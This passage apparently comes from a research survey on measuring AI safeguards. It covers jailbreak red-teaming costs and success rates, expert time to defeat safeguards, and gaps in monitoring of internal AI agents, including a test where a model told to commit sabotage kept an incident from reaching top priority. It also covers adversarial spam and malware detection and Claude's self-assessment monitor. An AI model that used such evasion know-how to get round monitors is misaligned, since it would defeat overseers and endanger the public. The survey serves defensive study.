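Skill made a large difference even without adaptation. For Grok 4.5, 6% of the attacks in the random search were universal, compared with 77% of those the expert chose. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 2% and 46%. The $58 and $278 are therefore costs for an attacker who picks techniques at random. Across the ten combinations of these two models with the five areas, the random and expert success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, so random search was a good predictor of where the expert would succeed. Both drew on the same 67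 techniques, though, so the correlation is weak evidence about an attacker who invents a new one.

The automated graders probably undercounted successful attacks. Compared with human labels, they missed 23.6% of harmful answers overall and 33% in biology, and wrongly counted 2.3% of the other answers as harmful. If they were equally likely to miss any harmful biology answer, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average, below the 75% needed to count as universal. Grok 4.5 may therefore have had universal jailbreaks in biology even though the report found none, compared with ten for its predecessor.

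FAR.AI published the tests as part of a minimal standard. According to Timm and colleagues, if a model fails this standard, attackers can defeat it with techniques that other developers already block.

### How long AISI's experts needed

AISI reports how long its own experts need to defeat a safeguard. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, described an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports a fortyfold difference between two models released six months apart for certain kinds of malicious request. AISI still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

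These times depend heavily on what the attacker wants. Davies reported 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, so a single time for a whole system could be very misleading. Davies also found that a model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to jailbreaks, and attributed improvements to investment in safeguards.

More recently, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

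Timm and colleagues later also tested GPT-5.5, and none of their 1,500 attacks was universal. The updates may have fixed the weakness that AISI found, so the two tests may have been of different safeguards. Even so, a model that passes a large fixed attack set may be one that experts could defeat, or had recently defeated, in less than a working day.

Expert hours may also become a less useful measure of how hard a system is to attack. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. With such a tool, the difficulty of another attack depends more on computing power and the number of queries the operator allows than on an expert's time.

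### Fixed sets and outside tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, includes results from fixed tests, adaptive tests and tests by outside organisations. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested whether the system refused harmful biology requests and allowed harmless ones.

| Test | Production safeguards | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
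|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's stored jailbreaks, high-risk biology: refused | Off | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| OpenAI's stored jailbreaks, cyber: refused | Off | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| SecureBio's harmful requests: refused | On | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| SecureBio's harmless requests: allowed | On | 99% | 95.3% |

The figures for stored jailbreaks measure the main model's refusals, not the recall of its monitors. They also exaggerate the difference between the two models. OpenAI generated the prompts with attacking models instructed to defeat earlier GPT models, so GPT-5.6 Sol was bound to do badly, just as ResNet-50 was on ImageNet-A. Astra's score is more informative because half of the prompts came from an attacker that had not contributed to its training data, but no attacker adapted its prompts to Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, gave the cyber figures of 91.5%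 and 59% without explaining how OpenAI had made the prompts.

Astra did worse on SecureBio's test, even though it had more safeguards in place. It failed to refuse 17.1% of the harmful requests, about six times the 2.7% for stored biology jailbreaks. The two tests use different requests, and SecureBio decided for itself which ones a system should refuse, so some of the gap may come from a disagreement about policy. Even so, the 2.7% is a poor guide to what an outsider with a different list of harmful requests would find.

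OpenAI also tested the model against attackers that adapt over several turns. It counts the model as successful at a budget of n attempts only if the model withstands all n, which reflects an attacker's situation more closely than an average over attempts. Separately, OpenAI's red-teamers searched for jailbreaks of the model with its safeguards in place, and they could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. They found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and OpenAI added mitigations.

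Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria, which covered both how much forbidden help an attack obtained and how much it reduced the model's abilities. The testers could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request, so they had better access than ordinary customers. OpenAI does not report how many hours the testers spent or how many attempts they made. Readers therefore cannot compare this result with the Constitutional Classifiers++ result, which took 1,736 hours, or judge how much confidence to place in the failure to find jailbreaks.

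### What outsiders cannot judge

The problem is greater for monitors of a company's own AI agents, because outsiders cannot test these monitors without the company's help. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reviews what Anthropic and OpenAI publish about monitors that read agents' transcripts after the agents have acted. It concludes that outsiders cannot assess how effective this monitoring is overall.

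Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks reach a human reviewer after later filters discard some of the flags. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. This is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour, because the monitor could still miss all the subtle cases.

An invented example shows how much can be lost between a flag and a response. Suppose a company monitors 90% of its agents' work, the monitor flags 95% of attacks, the later filters keep 80% of those flags, and reviewers recognise 90% of the attacks they see. The share of attacks that leads to action is

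0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 62%

Reporting only the 95% would leave out most of the failures. OpenAI's tests include a real case of this. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Sol, a lower-cost model, to carry out sabotage and avoid detection, a sensitive monitor built for that setting caught nearly every attempt. But the model had some success in keeping the production system from giving an incident top priority, the level that alerts the security team.

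GovAI recommends that companies report the share of activity they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach reviewers, the share that reviewers escalate, and the delay before detection. These figures are informative only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones, and AISI's study of test attacks found no settled way to show that they do. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report false positive rates, results on shared benchmarks, and how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards. It also recommends a separate report for each major deployment configuration, because one model may have different safeguards on different platforms.

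### Cost as a deterrent

Monitors can be useful even though red-teamers keep finding ways past them, because most attackers have limited time, money and skill. OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model of this type, and aims to make them hard to find. It also argues that someone planning a biological attack would need repeated help with many steps, so refusals, blocks and bans would together be a serious obstacle.

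On this view, an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours is progress, even though both systems eventually failed. Each failed attempt may also alert the operator, a risk that participants in an authorised exercise do not face. The time participants take to break a system in a bounty could therefore understate the difficulty of a real attack, but it could also overstate it because a prize of a few thousand dollars may not attract the most capable attackers.

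The cost of finding a jailbreak provides less protection if attackers can share it. If one person spends $14,000 on a universal jailbreak and 1,000 people use it, the cost is $14 each. The developer can limit this by finding and blocking the attack quickly, and Anthropic has invited people to report universal jailbreaks they see on public forums. A red-team exercise with fixed safeguards measures the cost of the first successful attack, but not how long that attack would keep working.

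*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others, so public safety depends on the accessible model with the weakest safeguards that can still do the task. If Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 can both help with a harmful task, safeguards that cost $14,000 to bypass on one do little to protect the public when those on the other cost $58 to bypass. The stronger safeguards still protect that developer's own system, and they matter more for tasks that only the best-defended models can do.

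Testing a safeguard can't show how many people are deterred by the difficulty of finding an attack. Red-teamers try to break the system because they were asked to, so their success rate doesn't reveal how often real users try or how many give up. The difficulty of finding an attack is even less relevant for a company's own AI agents. An agent with harmful aims would not be looking for the model that is easiest to attack, and it could achieve those aims with a single undetected act of sabotage, so the company needs to know what share of such acts its monitoring would miss.

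## Field observation of spam, malware and AI misuse detection

Spammers, malware authors and people who misuse AI systems attack safeguards for their own gain, whereas red-teamers do so because somebody asked them to. Some kinds of detector have faced such self-interested attackers for more than twenty years. Data from these detectors show what attackers do when nobody sets rules for them, but seldom separate natural shift from adversarially chosen shift. For example, this year's spam differs from last year's partly because products and news events have changed, and partly because spammers have dropped wording that filters learned to catch. Researchers often train a detector on older examples and test it on newer ones, which measures the effect of both kinds of shift together rather than natural shift alone.

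### Spam filtering as a game

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues distinguished natural from adversarial shift early, in *Adversarial Classification* (2004). They noted that learning methods designed for gradual change allowed the data to change over time but did not allow that change to depend on the classifier. They therefore modeled spam filtering as a game between a filter and a sender.

The filter is naive Bayes, the standard method for spam at the time. It treats each word as separate evidence for or against spam, adds up the evidence, and flags an email if the total exceeds a threshold. The sender knows the filter, pays a cost for every change to an email and gains a fixed amount if the email gets through. The sender looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the total below the threshold, and makes them only if

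cost of the changes < gain from getting through

A filter can succeed by making evasion unprofitable, even if it remains possible. Suppose an email's score is 6 points above the filter's threshold, each change to the email costs the sender 1, and success is worth 20. If each change lowers the score by 0.5, the sender needs 12 changes and makes them. If each change lowers it by only 0.25, the sender needs 24 and gives up, because they would cost more than success is worth.

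Dalvi and colleagues simulated this game on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. They also built a filter that anticipates the sender. For each email x′, it considers every spam message x that the sender would have turned into x′, and adds up their probabilities:

P(x′ after changes | spam) = sum of P(x | spam) over all such x

An email that looks harmless can then count as spam if it is what a sender would produce by disguising a common spam message.

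| Changes the sender may make | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the anticipating filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 (20%) | not reported |
| Adding up to 20 words | 481 (100%) | 93 (19%) |
| Adding up to 200 characters | 477 (99%) | 94 (20%) |
| Replacing up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 (85%) | 164 (34%) |

Neither filter wrongly flagged more than two legitimate messages in these tests.

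In the same paper, Dalvi and colleagues tested natural shift by training both filters on the mailing-list data and running them on a different collection of emails, without a sender who reacted to the filter. The results were only marginally worse than with filters trained on the second collection itself. The simulated sender did more damage on the second collection than on the first, so a developer who had tested only for natural shift would have greatly overestimated the ordinary filter.

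This opponent was simulated, though, and had advantages that real spammers lack. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call its perfect knowledge of the filter unrealistic and study how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to evade it. The anticipating filter had an advantage too, because the sender assumed it was still facing the ordinary one. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides adapt for many rounds, in the version where the sender adds words, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Words that the sender added became common in spam, so the next filter stopped treating them as signs of a legitimate email. The sender then dropped them, and they became signs of a legitimate email again. The result of a single test would therefore have depended on the round in which it took place.

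### Malware detectors tested on later samples

Malware researchers have larger collections of real attacks, but they have often tested detectors in ways that hide the effect of time. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) examined three published detectors of malicious Android apps using 129,000 apps spanning more than three years. Published F1 scores for such detectors had reached 0.99, and Pendlebury and colleagues attribute scores like these largely to two kinds of bias. Temporal bias arises when the data are split incorrectly by date, for example when the training data include apps that did not yet exist when the test apps appeared. Spatial bias arises when the proportion of malware in the data differs from the proportion detectors encounter in real use.

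A hypothetical detector that catches 95% of malware and wrongly flags 1% of harmless apps illustrates how much the second bias can matter. Its F1 score is 0.97 if half of the test apps are malware, 0.93 if 10% are, and 0.65 if 1% are, although the detector is the same each time. The share of malware in the test set can therefore inflate a score even when attackers have not changed their behavior.

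Retraining on new samples is the usual remedy when a detector's performance declines over time. The extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), reports that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently. Neither version was designed to determine how much of the decline comes from malware authors evading detection and how much from ordinary changes in software.

### Malware that antivirus products first missed

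In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) came closer to separating these effects. They collected 3.2 million files submitted to VirusTotal, a service that scans each file with about 70 antivirus products. They trained a detector on files from 52 weeks and tested it on files from the next 12. They also assembled a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that none of the products had detected at first. At least 30 days later, five or more unrelated products recognised each one as malware.

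The table compares results on the later files, the challenge set, and malware from families (groups of related programs) absent from the training data. Every test uses the same 303,000 harmless files. PR AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly the average share of flags that are correct as the threshold falls and recall rises. For random guessing, it equals the share of test files that are malicious.

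| Malicious files tested | Share of test files that are malicious | AUROC | PR AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later files | 50% | 0.9969 | 0.9971 |
| New families among the later files | 0.9% | not reported | 0.8992 |
| Challenge set | 2.0% | 0.9542 | 0.5722 |

Part of the fall in PR AUC from 0.9971 to 0.5722 occurs because malicious files are much rarer in the second test. Rarity cannot explain why the challenge files have a much lower PR AUC than the new families, because the new families are rarer still. AUROC does not depend on the proportion of malicious files. Its fall means that the chance of a random malicious file scoring lower than a random harmless one rose about fifteenfold, from 0.3% to 4.6%.

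Joyce and colleagues also trained a separate detector for each of six file types. On the later files, the specialised detector beat the general one for every type, by both AUROC and PR AUC. The challenge set gave the same ranking in 11 of the 12 comparisons, so testing on the later files was usually enough to identify the better detector. The exception was PR AUC for Android apps, where the specialised detector scored 0.24 and the general detector scored 0.76, a gap large enough to matter for phone security.

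The challenge set is still a fixed attack set for the detectors that Joyce and colleagues trained, because nobody adapted its files to them. The files evaded commercial products, just as one ResNet-50 misclassified the images in ImageNet-A. Some of the files may have evaded detection only because they were new. The set also overlaps the training period, so it may be easier than a set of later evasive files.

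Joyce and colleagues label a file harmless if no product flags it when it is rescanned at least 30 days after its first submission. Malware that every product still missed would therefore be labeled harmless, and a detector that caught it would be counted as raising a false alarm.

### Real attackers and gradients

Most attack algorithms in the re-tests of published defences follow the gradient, which shows which small change to an input would do the most damage. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that people who attack working systems rarely need such methods. Security forces attackers to spend more money and effort, so a sensible attacker chooses the least demanding method that works, and a sensible defender prioritises the most likely attacks. On this view, worst-case laboratory results overstate everyday risk.

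Working systems also contain more than one classifier. At Facebook, the content classifier that researchers usually attack is the last of four layers of defence against spam. The earlier layers check for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts and unusual patterns of behaviour. A blocked spammer typically cannot tell which layer blocked them, and the first layer stops the rapid repeated queries that many attack algorithms require.

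To study attackers' methods, Apruzzese and colleagues examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these, stopping once they had found 100 that could be deliberate evasions. The others they reviewed were just unlike the training data, for instance because a company had a new logo. The 100 possible evasions used simple changes to a page's appearance, some of which phishers had relied on for decades.

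The researchers reviewed only pages on which the detector was unsure, so the 100 pages, about 2% of those reviewed, do not give the share of phishing pages that evade the detector. A page that the detector confidently passed as harmless would be a more successful attack, but it could not have appeared in the sample. It is also impossible to tell from a finished page how its maker arrived at it. In slides for a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

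Simple methods can also be very effective, so monitors may not catch attackers even if they avoid using gradients. In a 2021 competition that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, contestants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. They could see each detector's score but not its code. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors. The winners used 320 queries and considerable expertise, while the fourth team used 9,982 queries, mostly automated. One person working alone finished in 12 days, with 608 queries.

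The dispute continues in newer work. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites the lack of known gradient attacks as a reason not to defend against them in network intrusion detection. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues that attackers could instead search by trial and error, and that this search would otherwise work much like a gradient attack.

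### Rare attackers and large harms

How common a type of attacker is matters less when a single success could be catastrophic. Suppose 10,000 casual attackers each have a 0.1% chance of success and ten skilled attackers each have a 50% chance. On average, the casual attackers succeed ten times and the skilled ones five times, so about 0.15% of all attackers succeed. If every success does the same damage, the casual attackers cause two thirds of it. If a skilled attacker's success does 1,000 times as much damage as a casual attacker's, the skilled attackers cause 99.8% of the total. An operator who knew only the overall success rate could not tell these two cases apart.

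This affects spam filters and AI monitors differently. Dalvi and colleagues treat one spam message that reaches a user as relatively insignificant, and penalise a wrongly blocked email 10 to 1,000 times as heavily. The developer of a monitor for biological weapons would consider a missed detection worse than a false alarm, and so has more reason to care about the worst case.

A rare method may also become common. Zhang and colleagues report that in late 2025 Anthropic disrupted a campaign in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude to attempt intrusions into about thirty organisations. The model carried out most of the operation. By September 2026, criminal groups and hacktivists were running similar campaigns. This is evidence that a way of using AI spread within a year. It does not establish that a particular method of evading monitors spread with it, although a shared jailbreak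 would take each additional user very little effort to use.

*An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, offers a way to account for both sides of the argument. Its hypothetical developer uses red-teaming to estimate how much effort evasion requires, then enters the estimate into a quantitative model of how much a safeguard reduces risk. Such a model can reflect that most attackers would give up, but its results depend on assumptions about the few who would persist.

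### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

Field data on AI misuse come mostly from the companies that run the systems. Anthropic has used Claude's self-assessment since June 2026. After each reply, Claude records whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review it. Zhang and colleagues report a detection rate of 78% for Claude Fable 5 with false alarms held to 1%, rising to 94% for conversations that need review most urgently. Both rates are measured against a stronger prompted classifier.

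凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news site's article about Anthropic's work, gives results for this monitor under both kinds of shift. To test it on unfamiliar harms, Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data. The monitor still flagged nearly the same share of such conversations, and for fraud the share stayed at 80% to 90% or more. But when Anthropic tested the monitor for blocking attacks live, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. Attackers could see which message had triggered the block and try again with different wording.

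A rough calculation shows how misleading the first kind of result would have been. If the monitor had stopped 78% of successful attacks and attackers had not reacted, the success rate would have fallen from 79% to about 17%. The comparison is inexact because the attacks in the live test may have been harder to recognise than ordinary misuse from the start.

Anthropic responded by limiting what attackers can learn. According to 凤凰网, the monitor runs in the background, and the system groups its flags by organisation every night. Accounts with several high-priority flags in a day go to the safety team. Attackers get no immediate signal to adapt to, at least until the company acts against the account. Claude has already answered by then, which is a serious drawback if one answer is enough to do serious harm, though a minor one for a fraud operation that needs thousands of answers.

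### Misuse that no monitor flags

The 78% is a measure of agreement with another classifier, and the true share of harmful conversations that the monitor catches could be higher or lower. Suppose 1,000 conversations are truly harmful and the stronger classifier flags 600 of them. Self-assessment flags 78% of those, which is 468. If it also flags 10% of the 400 that the stronger classifier missed, its true recall is

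(468 + 40) / 1,000 ≈ 51%

If it flags half of the 400, its true recall is 67%. The comparison can also understate recall, because it counts a miss when the stronger classifier wrongly flags a harmless conversation and Claude correctly does not.

Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. In one review, according to 凤凰网, it found that a single customer had committed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse. These findings are evidence that the new monitor works. They also mean that earlier figures on misuse were incomplete, and current figures may be incomplete too.

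Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from two overlapping samples, and an operator could apply the same formula to two monitors:

total ≈ (flagged by A × flagged by B) / flagged by both

If monitor A flags 600 harmful conversations, monitor B flags 500 and both flag 400, the estimated total is 750. Together they have found 700, so about 50 remain. The formula can correct for accidental misses, but it assumes that a conversation missed by A is no more likely than any other to be missed by B. If opponents have made another 1,000 harmful conversations look harmless to both monitors, none of the three counts changes and the estimate is still 750.

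Cases can also be missing because no monitor was running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people produced some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off blocking and the logging of flags, so the lack of flags from this traffic gave no information about misuse.

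Anthropic had kept the conversations, so it could search them later. *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026) reports that the company scanned them with Claude Sonnet 5 and manually checked 62 flagged conversations that did not come from red-teaming. None contained misuse that gave an attacker practical help. This is reassuring, but the second monitor too could only flag misuse it was able to recognise.

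*Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a tool that looks for misuse in traffic from customers who do not allow Anthropic to retain their conversations. The data stay in the customer's own cloud. The tool is meant to find misuse spread across many requests, which a monitor could miss if it scored each request separately.

Threat reports add detail about adversaries, but they cannot supply a miss rate. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and describes sophisticated actors who continuously test the company's safeguards and try to get around its detection methods. Anthropic says that it selected the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. The report also includes only cases that somebody detected, so the changes that best helped actors evade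 detection are the least likely to appear.

Only one of the misuse cases in the report involved Claude Fable or Mythos-class models, Anthropic's most capable. That case concerned distillation, the use of one model's outputs to train another. Stronger safeguards may have kept attackers away from these models, attackers may have had less access to them or less time to use them, or attackers may have used them without being caught. The published cases are compatible with all three explanations. Outsiders cannot test the monitors to find out which is right, because independent researchers have no access to frontier AI companies' monitoring systems, as *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* points out.
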